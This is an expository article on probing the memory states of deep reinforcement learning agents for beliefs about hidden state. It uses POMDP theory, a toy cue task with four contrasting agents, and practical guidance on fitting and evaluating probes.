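# Probing deep reinforcement learning agents for maps and beliefs about hidden state

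## Partial observability, agent memory and beliefs

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, called an agent, to act by rewarding it for results. The agent often has only partial information. For example, a navigating agent sees one corridor but not the floor plan, and a card player sees only its own hand. To do well, the agent must remember information from earlier steps, and researchers study what it remembers. They record the activations that serve as the agent's memory and train a small decoder, called a probe, to predict from them a fact that the agent cannot observe. Researchers have used probes to decode positions, floor plans and the situations of other players from the memory of trained agents. It is harder to establish whether such results show that an agent has a map or a belief and acts on it. The answer also bears on an old claim from control theory that anything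 that controls its environment well must contain a model of it.

### Acting on partial information

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its *policy* is the rule that picks the action, possibly with some randomness. The *return* is the sum of future rewards, usually discounted so that a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, for some γ between 0 and 1. The *value* of a situation is the expected return from it under a given policy, and the *Q-function* gives the expected return for each action the agent might take first. An agent that knew the best policy's Q-function could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the return.

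In a Markov decision process, the simplest setting, the agent sees the complete state of the environment, meaning everything about the present that affects what happens next. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives observations that depend on the state but don't fully reveal it. The classic illustration, from Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, is a robot in a large office building. Its wheels sometimes overshoot, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to its sensors. If the robot maps its latest observation directly to an action, it must do the same thing in every place that looks the same.

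An agent that acts only on its current observation can lose an arbitrarily large amount of return. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with an example of two states that look identical. In the first state, action A gives a reward of R and leads to the second state, while action B gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, the actions swap roles. An agent that could tell the states apart would receive R at every step, for a return of R/(1−γ). A deterministic memoryless policy always picks the same action, so it receives R at most once and −R at every other step. Its return is lower by at least 2γR/(1−γ), which grows without limit as R grows. Choosing between the actions at random with equal probability raises the average reward to zero. Alternating A and B does better, receiving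 −R at most once, but it requires the agent to remember its previous action.

The benefit of memory in a given task has to be measured. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, call a task memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state outscore agents with less, other things being roughly equal. One example is a version of the game Battleship in which the observation reveals only whether the last shot hit, so the player has to remember where it has already fired. They also found that some popular tasks don't follow this pattern. In simulated walking tasks with the positions or velocities masked, recurrent agents more often than not outscored memoryless agents that saw everything. A high score in such a task is therefore poor evidence that the agent's memory has recovered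 the masked quantity.

### How a recurrent agent remembers

The *history* is the full list of observations and actions in the episode so far. It contains everything the agent could use to choose an action, but it gets longer with every step. One remedy is to keep only a short window, and agents for Atari video games commonly received the last four screens stacked together. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, gave their network one screen at a time and used a recurrent layer to retain information from earlier screens. This was a viable alternative to stacking, even when the screen flickered.

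A recurrent network carries a vector of activations from one step to the next and updates it by a fixed rule:

m_t = u(m_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Here m_t is the *memory state* at step t, a_{t−1} is the last action and o_t is the new observation. The policy or the Q-function then takes m_t as its input. The network's weights define the rule u. Training adjusts these weights over many episodes, and they stay fixed once training ends. The memory state is reset in each episode and changes at every step, so it must hold whatever the agent has learned about the current maze or opponent. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs), the usual choices in this field, are versions of u with learned gates that control how much of the old memory state is kept.

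The term "hidden state" has two meanings in this literature. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022), as in most writing on recurrent networks, it refers to the network's activations. Tao and colleagues use it for the states of the environment that underlie the observations. Here, *hidden state* always means the facts about the environment that the agent does not observe, and *memory state* always means the network's vector of activations.

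### The belief and its update

An ideal memory would, in general, need to hold more than a best guess at the hidden state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that is probably on the fourth floor but might be on the seventh. It may do best to stop and read a sign, but a best guess alone gives it no reason to. They therefore use the *belief*, the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. A belief in this sense is a mathematical object that anyone with a correct model of the environment can compute, which leaves open whether a trained agent has anything like it.

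Computing the belief does not require going back over the whole history. Write b(s) for the old probability of state s, T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(o | s′, a) for the probability of observing o on arrival in s′. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

This rule is the *belief filter*. The sum applies the dynamics to the old probabilities to get a prediction, the factor O reweights the prediction by how likely the observation is in each state, and the denominator makes the result add up to one.

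Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other squares look alike. Moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way; a move into the end of the row leaves the agent in place. At the start, each of the three ordinary squares has probability 1/3. After the agent moves east, the prediction step gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. The agent does not see the goal, which rules out the third square, and dividing the rest by 0.667 gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The belief now favours the easternmost square, even though the agent's observations have all been identical.

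The filter and the recurrent network both combine an old summary with the last action and the new observation. This similarity in form is why Lambrechts and colleagues expect trained memories to resemble beliefs. It justifies looking for a resemblance but doesn't establish it, because the filter needs T and O, which a reinforcement-learning agent never receives. In large environments, nobody can compute the filter exactly even when T and O are known.

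### Enough to act on, but not the least that is enough

The belief is a *sufficient statistic* for optimal control, a classical result that goes back to Karl Johan Åström in 1965. An agent that keeps the belief and discards the history can still achieve the highest return available to any agent with the full history. This holds because the future in a POMDP depends on the past only through the present state. Two histories that lead to the same distribution over the present state therefore lead to the same distribution over all later observations and rewards, whatever plan the agent follows. The same action is then best after both histories, and the Q-function depends on the history only through the belief.

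The result holds for the standard model. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that a belief over the current state is no longer sufficient when observations or actions take effect with a lag. The theorem also shows only that the belief is sufficient, not that an agent needs it or that training will produce it.

Other summaries of the history can work as well as the belief. The complete history is trivially sufficient. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, state two conditions under which an agent can act on a summary without losing performance: the summary and the chosen action must together determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the summary's next value. The belief meets both conditions, and in particular models simpler summaries do too. For linear systems with Gaussian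 noise and quadratic costs, a running estimate of the state can replace the whole distribution.

An agent loses no reward by merging two beliefs that call for the same action now and later. In *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) asked how much return an agent must lose with B bits of memory, which can take only 2^B values. They derived a lower bound on the loss from cases where confusing two beliefs leads to the wrong action. In one of their examples, a target wanders around a ring of K positions while a sensor sometimes reports its position and sometimes only its latest displacement. The agent earns a reward for naming the position exactly, so every position calls for a different action. With error-free readings and K a multiple of 2^B, the best possible agent loses a fraction 1 − 2^B/K of the reward on the displacement-only steps. With eight positions and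 two bits, it loses half.

In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) take this further for continuous control. They argue that a recurrent policy need only track how the value changes with the state, because the optimal action depends on the belief only through that quantity. But their experiments show that trained networks can't be assumed to follow such a theory. On a stabilisation task, most memories trained on reward alone held no more of the predicted structure than a linear decoder could recover from the environment's state itself. Getting more of that structure into the memories took an additional training objective.

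Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) found in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* that, across eight tasks, the encodings that best preserved a belief did not necessarily lead to good control. They computed approximate beliefs with a particle filter, which represents a distribution by a weighted sample of possible states, and varied only how they encoded these beliefs for the policy.

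### The cue task

In a toy example, a treasure lies up or down with equal probability. The agent sees three cues in sequence, each of which independently points the right way 80% of the time. The cues then disappear and the agent chooses a direction. The hidden state is a single bit that never changes.

Each up-cue is four times as likely if the treasure is up (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds of "up" by 4, and each down-cue divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, the order of the cues drops out, and only the net count n matters, the number of up-cues minus the number of down-cues. The odds are 4^n, and the probability of "up" is

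P(up) = 4^n / (1 + 4^n) = 1 / (1 + 4^(−n))

Two agreeing up-cues give 16/17, or 0.941. Two conflicting cues give 0.5, exactly where the agent began.

| Net count n | Probability of "up" | Log-odds of "up" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 4.16 |

For negative n, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) change sign and the probability is one minus the value shown. The log-odds equal n ln 4, so they rise by 1.39 with each step in n. The probability rises by 0.3, then 0.141, then 0.044 as n goes from 0 to 3. A straight line through its first two values would reach 1.1 at n = 2, above the maximum possible probability of 1. A memory that only counts cues therefore stores the log-odds up to a constant factor, but computing the probability from that count requires a nonlinear function.

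*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) generalises this. It shows that when the state stays fixed or moves by a deterministic one-to-one rule, the logarithm of the unnormalised belief updates by adding the log-likelihood of each new observation, which a linear recurrent network can do exactly. When the state moves at random, the update has to mix probabilities before taking the logarithm, and in general no linear rule reproduces it.

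The task also shows how much information an agent can discard without making worse choices. The eight possible histories of three cues lead to only four beliefs (n = −3, −1, 1 or 3) and two best actions, since only the sign of n decides the choice. An agent that follows the majority finds the treasure 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for one that remembers only the last cue and 50% for one with no memory. At the moment of choice, an agent that remembers only whether the cues were mostly up or mostly down does as well as one that remembers the exact probability.

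### What a probe is for

A *probe* is a decoder that researchers train on an agent's recorded memory states to predict a chosen fact. No gradient passes back to the agent, so training the probe does not change the agent's memory. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) probed networks that had learned by predicting observations. They trained separate decoders to recover position and orientation from the memory, and contrasted this "glass-box" evaluation with the usual "black-box" one, which judges a memory by how useful it is for some task.

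In the cue task, one could record the memory state after the third cue in many episodes and train a probe to predict either the treasure's location or the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to "up". No probe on that memory can be expected to predict the location correctly more than 89.6% of the time, because the cues don't contain enough information to do better. But the probability is an exact function of the cues, so a suitable probe could recover it perfectly from a good enough memory.

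In either case, the probe is meant to test whether this kind of decoder can extract information about the chosen fact from the memory state in episodes it was not fitted to.

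## What it could mean that an agent has a belief

In the cue task, a probe that predicts the treasure's location from an agent's memory 89.6% of the time is as accurate as the cues allow. A researcher could claim from this result that the memory contains information about the treasure, or that the agent has a belief about the treasure and acts on it. The result fully supports the first claim but barely supports the second. Three more claims lie between these two in strength, and each of the five needs its own kind of evidence.

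### Five claims

The weakest claim is that the memory state contains *information* about the hidden state. Someone who knew the memory state could then predict the hidden state better than someone who didn't. The usual measure is the mutual information

I(Z; m) = H(Z) − H(Z | m)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the hidden fact Z, in bits, and H(Z | m) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the memory state m. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the fact that a probe gives a lower bound on this quantity. The probe's expected cross-entropy loss can't fall below H(Z | m), so a low loss on held-out data is evidence that the information is there. A high loss doesn't show that it is absent, because a better probe might find it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing in language research, accordingly reports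 an argument for using the most complex probe available when the aim is to estimate information.

A stronger claim is that a *simple probe can read* the information. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define decodability relative to a family of decoders and a tolerated error, so a memory may be decodable by a neural network but not by a linear probe. Suppose an agent's memory held a random bit and a second bit that matched it after an up-cue and differed from it after a down-cue. The two bits together would determine the cue exactly, but logistic regression, which only adds up separate contributions, would give each cue a probability of 0.5 every time. In Su and Zhang's own example, a representation holds only the square of a normally distributed quantity with mean zero. A decoder can recover the quantity's size but not its sign, so no decoder can estimate the quantity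 with a lower mean squared error than always guessing zero.

The next claim is that the memory encodes the *whole distribution*, including its uncertainty. A probe's accuracy can't establish this. Uncertain predictions can't either, because a probe will also produce them when the memory has lost information. The test is whether the probe's probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule for each history. When researchers can't compute the Bayesian probabilities, they can at least look for uncertainty with a known pattern. Guo and colleagues did this in a grid room where the agent saw only a small square around itself. Their decoder spread its probability over many positions until a wall came into view at step 32, when it narrowed to three neighbouring positions. The remaining uncertainty took another 20 steps to resolve.

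A claim that an agent *updates* its belief is about successive memory states. If the belief filter is given the belief decoded at one step, along with the next action and observation, its output should match the belief that the same probe decodes at the next step. On a stricter reading, the agent must also compute the new belief from the old one, without using a stored record of past observations.

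The strongest claim is that the policy acts on the belief. Evidence for this has to include how the policy behaves. Typically, researchers change the belief in the agent's memory, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the action changes as predicted.

### Four agents with the same task

Four simple agents for the cue task show how these claims come apart. Write +1 for an up-cue and −1 for a down-cue.

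- The *count agent* stores the net count n and goes up if it is positive.
- The *slot agent* stores the three cues in three separate slots, and its policy adds them up.
- The *last-cue agent* stores only the latest cue and follows it.
- The *unread-slots agent* stores all three cues, exactly as the slot agent does, but its policy reads only the last slot.

The table shows what happens after the cues up, up, down, when the exact probability of "up" is 0.8. The probe is a logistic regression fitted to each agent's memory over many episodes.

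| Agent | Memory | Probe's probability of "up" | Action | Information about the treasure | Success over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | +1 | 0.8 | up | 0.594 bits | 89.6% |
| Slot | +1, +1, −1 | 0.8 | up | 0.594 bits | 89.6% |
| Last-cue | −1 | 0.2 | down | 0.278 bits | 80% |
| Unread-slots | +1, +1, −1 | 0.8 | down | 0.594 bits | 80% |

The last-cue agent's memory contains information that a simple probe can read, and its policy acts on that information. The probe is also well calibrated, since it is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. But the memory doesn't encode the belief, because it doesn't distinguish three up-cues, which warrant a probability of 0.985, from two down-cues followed by an up-cue, which warrant 0.2.

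In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measure the usable information that a representation holds beyond a chosen baseline. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) similarly defines representation as the information that internal states share with the environment once the sensor states are known. With the latest cue as the baseline, three slots add 0.316 bits about the treasure and the last-cue memory adds none. But neither measure accounts for the policy, so the unread-slots agent scores as well as the slot agent.

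### When the probe does the inference

On the slot agent's memory, the logistic regression returns the exact posterior probability, although nothing in that memory has combined the cues. The probe fits the formula

log-odds of "up" = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the contents of the slots. Bayes' rule gives log-odds of (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) ln 4. With enough episodes, fitting therefore drives b to zero and each weight to ln 4, or about 1.39. The probe has learned to add the cues, and it has learned from the labelled episodes how reliable they are.

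If the cues were right only 60% of the time, the same slots would hold the same kinds of entries, and a refitted probe would again return the exact posterior, now with weights of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The model of the environment that Bayes' rule requires is therefore in the probe's weights. The count agent's memory already contains the sum, so the probe only has to supply the factor ln 4.

Researchers often use linear probes to keep the probe from computing the belief itself. That doesn't help here, because the inference is a sum, which a linear probe can compute. Linear probes are a better safeguard when the hidden state changes at random. The exact update then has to mix probabilities, as Zhao and colleagues showed, and a linear probe on a plain record of observations can't in general reproduce the result. A linear probe's success is therefore stronger evidence that the agent computed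 the belief when the belief is harder to compute from the raw history.

Researchers can tell the count agent from the slot agent by probing for information that a belief would discard, such as order. Up-up-down and up-down-up lead to the same belief, but a probe can recover the order from the slots and not from the count. If the order is easy to read, the memory holds more than a belief, and a successful belief probe may itself have combined the memory's contents into a belief.

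Guo and colleagues tested whether probes could locate objects in simulated 3D environments from an agent's memory. The probes' loss was between 0.04 and 0.05 in a room where the objects never moved, and between 0.48 and 0.50 in a room where their positions changed at random each episode. They concluded that in the unchanging room the probe had probably memorised the positions and the agent's memory didn't encode them.

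The same worry applies to *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), which trained a transformer on more than two million simulated poker hands. From its activations, a linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand (a pair, two pairs and so on) about 80% of the time, and a two-layer probe about 98%. The rank follows from the cards by the rules of the game, so the two-layer probe may have computed some of it itself. For the uncertain part of the game, Kamel and colleagues trained a two-layer probe to predict the player's chance of winning, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with simulated estimates. They present this as evidence of an internal belief state, and it does show that the activations contain relevant information. But a chance of winning is a single number, and many different distributions over the opponents' cards would give the same one. A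 correlation of 0.59 with that number is therefore weak evidence that the network encodes the whole distribution, and it doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe found.

### The same memory with a different policy

The slot agent and the unread-slots agent have identical memories at every step of every episode. Any test based only on the memory must therefore give the same result for both, however good the probe is. The claims about information, readability, uncertainty and updating are all about the memory, so none of them can imply that the policy acts on the belief.

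The probabilities decoded from the slots after each cue match the belief filter's (0.8, 0.941, 0.8 for up, up, down). One might still object that the slots aren't really a belief filter, because the memory never computes a new belief from an old one. This objection doesn't apply if the memory instead holds the running count and the latest cue, and the policy reads only the latest cue. The count then follows the filter exactly, even in this strict sense of updating, and the agent still finds the treasure only 80% of the time.

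Su and Zhang prove that a decodable quantity need not affect the output, using a classifier whose representation has two parts, M and an independent quantity Z. A decoder recovers M perfectly, but the classifier's output depends only on the sign of Z. The problem is harder to detect in the cue task, because the part of the representation that the policy uses is correlated with the belief. An agent that follows the last cue acts differently from one that follows the belief only when the first two cues agree and the third contradicts them, which happens in 16% of episodes. In those episodes the belief is right 80% of the time and the last cue 20%, which accounts for the whole difference in success between the two agents. In the other 84%, the decoded belief correctly predicts the action of the agent that follows the last cue, even though that agent doesn't use the belief.

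Whether an agent passes a test of use also depends on which variable is tested. Su and Zhang define a classifier as using M if setting M to different values changes the distribution of its outputs. If M is the treasure's location, the unread-slots agent uses M, because moving the treasure changes the last cue and therefore the action. If M is the content of the first slot, which the belief depends on, the agent does not use M. A test of whether an agent uses its belief therefore has to distinguish the belief from simpler signals that usually match it.

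Trained networks and brains also contain decodable information that plays no evident part in what they do. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which a linguistic property had the same value in every training example and so couldn't help the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's representations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives the example of human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the agent moved at random, so its memory had no influence on its actions, however much a decoder could read from it.

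### Acting well on less than a belief

The opposite mistake is to treat a missing belief as a defect. After the third cue, an agent that keeps only one bit for the majority chooses as well as an agent that keeps the full count. A probe for the exact probability fails on that bit because it returns 0.896 whenever the majority is up, while the correct probability is either 0.8 or 0.985.

The timing matters, though, because after two cues the agent has to distinguish two up-cues, which settle the choice, from one cue of each kind, which leaves the choice to the third cue. If it did not keep that distinction, it would find the treasure less often.

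The discarded uncertainty can also be valuable if the agent has different choices. Suppose the treasure is worth 1 and the agent can instead take a guaranteed reward of 0.9. An agent with the exact belief would look for the treasure when all three cues agree and take the guaranteed reward otherwise, averaging 0.944. An agent with only the majority bit can't tell whether all three cues agree, so it does best by always taking the 0.9.

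*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes usefulness relative to the task in the same way. By one standard it describes, the ideal representation is sufficient and minimal, so it holds everything the task requires and nothing else. By that standard, the majority bit is a better memory than the full belief in the original task, but it is inadequate once the sure payment is on offer. If a probe finds no belief, a researcher therefore still has to show that the agent loses reward by lacking one before calling this a failure.

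### How much the word should require

Researchers who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether a given agent has a belief. On a permissive view, "belief" should mean only an accessible sufficient statistic. Guo and colleagues use the word roughly this way. They count a memory as encoding a belief if separate decoders can recover both the hidden state and the uncertainty from it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a related and long philosophical tradition that explains representation as carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. If that tradition is right, probes bear directly on what a network represents.

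The permissive view suits the common engineering aim of building something new on top of the memory. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) probed a language model just before each action to predict whether it needed to compress its history or recall something from it. A linear probe ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 83.1% of the time for compression and 76.5% for recall. Predictions from simple facts such as context length scored 75.8% and 54.9%. They then built a controller that uses the model's state to determine when to compress. This can work whether or not the model itself uses the signal, and Wang and colleagues describe their claims as "predictive rather than causal".

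One objection to the permissive view is that it attributes beliefs to too many things. The full history is a sufficient statistic, so a log file would have beliefs as long as someone could decode it easily. Another objection is that the view can't account for error. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information as before, so a purely informational account can't explain the mistake as a misrepresentation. Similarly, if an agent in the cue task stored the count with its sign reversed and its policy read it as normal, it would find the treasure 10.4% of the time. A probe would still return the exact posterior, because it would learn a negative weight.

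Stricter accounts therefore look at what the rest of the system does with a state. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) follows the philosopher Fred Dretske in separating information from representation. A system can share a great deal of information with its surroundings and still have no state that functions as a representation of them. Harding proposes three criteria for representation, which are that a pattern of activations carries information about a property, that the system uses this information for its task, and that the pattern can misrepresent the property. If the system uses the information, weakening it while leaving everything else unchanged should make the output worse. If the pattern misrepresents the property in a particular case, changing it to indicate something closer to the truth should make the output better.

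Applying the criterion of misrepresentation to a belief requires choosing what the belief represents. Suppose the treasure is up and the cues are up, down, down. The count agent goes down and fails. Its memory is wrong as a representation of the treasure's *location*, and correcting it would have led the agent to the treasure. But the same memory is right as a representation of the *probability*, because the cues warrant only 0.2 for "up". The unread-slots agent can fail in another way, by going down after up, up, down even though its memory supports 0.8 for "up". Baker and colleagues call this kind of error misuse, meaning that the system has the information in a usable form but handles it wrongly.

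*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation doesn't belong among Harding's criteria, since neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes findings less general. For reinforcement-learning agents, the tie to a task seems hard to avoid, because a new payment option can change which parts of the belief matter. Baker and colleagues leave the question open and distinguish three concepts of representation (information, usable information and information in use) that suit different research projects. In their terms, linear decoding shows how a system *could* work, but showing how it *does* work requires causal evidence.

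*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) makes the most demanding proposal for belief in particular. It requires a belief-like state in a language model to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in a way appropriate to belief, and it treats each requirement as a matter of degree. Two of these requirements need care when applied to probed agents. Coherence includes obeying the laws of probability, but a standard classification probe produces probabilities that add up to one whatever the memory contains, so it meets that part of the requirement automatically. Uniformity is a real test, because it would require one probe to work across layouts and at every step of an episode.

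Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also change over time as Bayes' rule prescribes. They note that philosophers accept requirements on beliefs at a single time much more widely than requirements on how beliefs change. The case for requiring proper updating is stronger in partially observable tasks, because the belief there is defined by how it responds to each new observation and the requirement has testable consequences. For example, if the agents receive a fourth cue, the count agent adds it and has the right belief again, but the slot agent has no slot for it.

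## Recording an agent's memory and fitting a probe

The toy agents in the cue task had memories small enough to read directly. A trained network's memory is a vector of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, so researchers use a regression, called a probe, to find facts in it. They freeze the agent, run it in a simulator and record its memory alongside the facts they want to decode. They then fit the probe to some of the episodes and score it on the rest. A poor choice at any of these steps can turn a chance-level score into a near-perfect one, or the reverse, without any change in the agent.

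Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, document their choices in unusual detail. Their agent combines an LSTM with an external memory of ten slots, each holding 256 numbers. One of its tasks, Endless T-Maze, resembles the cue task. The agent walks through a series of corridors. Each corridor shows a left or right cue at its start, and the agent must turn in that direction at the junction at the end. The cue is visible for only one step, and each new corridor makes the old cue obsolete.

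### Freezing the agent and logging episodes

Researchers freeze the agent's weights before collecting data, because further training can change how the memory encodes a fact. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) saved versions of a language model during reinforcement learning on a counting task with seven hidden states. Linear probes on two versions only 15 training iterations apart scored 1.00 and 0.46.

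The choice of version therefore matters. In the main experiments, which used small recurrent networks, Allchin always probed the final version. Shchendrigin and colleagues probed the version that had succeeded most often in separate validation episodes. Either rule is sound, but picking the version with the best probe score would inflate the result.

The log must also pair each fact with the right memory state. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated houses while sensing only their own position and heading. Such an agent can detect a collision only from the next observation, which shows that its position barely changed when it tried to move. Wijmans and colleagues therefore decoded the collision from the memory state after that observation.

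Recording an agent's memory one update too early can make a probe miss information the agent is about to store. When a new cue appeared in Endless T-Maze, a probe on the memory slots scored 0.52 just before the agent wrote to them and 0.99 just after, where 0.5 is chance.

### Choosing the target

The simplest target for a probe is the true hidden state, which the simulator provides at every step. Researchers can instead use the exact belief if they can compute it. After two up-cues in the cue task, a probe trained on the treasure's location gets the label "up" in 16 episodes out of 17 on average and "down" in the other, while a probe trained on the belief gets the label 0.941 every time. With unlimited data, both would learn the same probability, but the probe trained on the belief needs fewer episodes because its labels contain no noise.

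The target also needs a suitable form. Headings of 359° and 1° are almost the same, but a regression on degrees treats them as 358° apart. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) avoids this by fitting separate probes for the cosine and sine of each angle.

Guo and colleagues divided positions into cells and trained a classifier, which can spread its probability over several cells. They tested this in an environment with two parallel hallways, where the agent at first could not tell which one it was in. A regression that minimises squared error would have predicted a point between the hallways, where the agent could never be.

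Past facts can test memory more directly than present ones, because the current observation may already reveal the present. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained an LSTM agent to steer a simulated drone past moving aircraft that it sensed only intermittently. They scored probes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

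| Target | Score |
|---|---|
| Drone's current position | 0.80–0.86 |
| Current distance to the nearest aircraft | 0.72 |
| Position and distance 10 steps earlier | 0.72–0.84 |
| Position and distance 30 steps earlier | 0.55–0.64 |
| Distance 10 steps later | 0.70 |
| Distance 30 steps later | 0.69 |
| Agent's next action | 0.91 |

Some of these scores are unsurprising, because a probe that recovered only the present would do well on both the recent past and the near future. Ten steps last one second, in which the drone travels 1.5 metres and its distance to the nearest aircraft changes by at most 2 metres, in a region 20 metres across. A fair baseline would predict the past or future fact from the present one. Wijmans and colleagues reduced the problem by decoding the displacement between the agent's present and past positions, so knowing the present position was not enough. The high score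 for the next action is also unsurprising, as Conrad and colleagues note, because the policy computes the action from the same memory.

### Choosing what to record

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step. The cell vector stores information, and the hidden vector is the gated part of it that the rest of the network reads. Conrad and colleagues probed only the hidden vector, which had 64 units. Wijmans and colleagues recorded both vectors in all three layers of their network, for a total of 3,072 numbers per step. Information missing from the hidden vector may still be in the cell vector, because a closed gate can temporarily keep it out of the hidden vector.

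An agent with an external memory has more places to probe. At the junctions of corridors 50 steps long, Shchendrigin and colleagues could decode the current cue with a score of 1.00 from the LSTM's hidden vector, 0.99 from the memory slots after the write, and only 0.60 from the vector the agent had just retrieved from the slots. Probing the slots alone would have shown that the agent had stored the cue, but not that little of it was linearly readable in the retrieved vector.

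A transformer has activations at every layer for every item in its input, so researchers must choose both a layer and a position to probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes as a way to compare layers and found that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper ones. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes probes for unlabelled subgoals in a six-layer transformer. The probes' accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network.

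Trying every layer and reporting the best test score would overstate the probe's accuracy, because the best score is partly luck. For language models, Allchin chose the layer on one set of episodes and reported the score on another. The score also depended on the position in the input. In one trained model, a linear probe scored 0.54 at the token where the model chose its action and 0.81 at the end of the preceding log.

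### Fitting a linear or non-linear probe

For a numerical target y, the usual linear probe is *ridge regression*. Given memory states m_i and targets y_i, it chooses weights W and an offset b to minimise

Σ_i ‖y_i − W m_i − b‖² + α‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second, scaled by α, penalises large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting accidental patterns when the memory has many units.

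For a target with several classes, *logistic regression* gives class k the probability

p(k | m) = exp(w_k·m + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·m + b_j)

and minimises

−Σ_i log p(y_i | m_i) + λ‖W‖²

where w_k is the row of W for class k and λ again sets the penalty. Shchendrigin and colleagues used ridge classifiers with α = 10. A ridge classifier for two classes codes them as −1 and +1, fits a ridge regression and takes the sign of its prediction. It yields a decision but no calibrated probability, so it suits a question about the cue better than one about a belief.

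Before fitting, researchers usually rescale each memory unit to have mean zero and standard deviation one. Without this step, the penalty would be larger for units with small activations, because they need larger weights to have the same effect. The means and standard deviations should come from the training episodes alone.

A different penalty, on the absolute values of the weights, pushes many of them to zero and shows how few numbers a probe needs. With it, Wijmans and colleagues predicted collisions with 96% accuracy from 10 of the 3,072 numbers, compared with 98% from all of them.

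Non-linear probes are usually small neural networks. The one in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and its training stops when the error on a validation set no longer falls. According to *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), larger probes need more data and may learn the task themselves.

But a linear probe can miss information that the agent has. In another of Shchendrigin and colleagues' tasks, Rune T-Maze, symbols along a single corridor could reverse the cue, cancel the next symbol or repeat the last one. On the version with all three symbols, the agents' success rate was 1.00 over 300 episodes each, so the vector that fed the policy must have contained enough information to choose the correct turn. Yet a linear probe on that vector scored only 0.64 in a separate set of episodes. The policy had two hidden layers between this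 vector and the action, so it could use nonlinear combinations of features, which a linear probe can't.

### Splitting the data by episode

Neighbouring steps in an episode are nearly identical, so if researchers assign steps to the training and test sets at random, almost every test step will have a close copy in the training set.

Suppose each of 128 episodes has a hidden bit, set by a coin toss, that the agent never observes, and each episode leaves its own constant pattern across 256 memory units. Because there are more units than episodes, a linear probe can generally fit any assignment of bits to these patterns. If the data is split by step, so that the same episodes appear in both the training and test sets, the probe would score 100% on the test set because it has already been fitted to those patterns. Splitting by episode would give the correct result of about 50%, which is chance.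 A large drop in accuracy from the first split to the second is a sign that the probe was identifying episodes rather than decoding the hidden bit.

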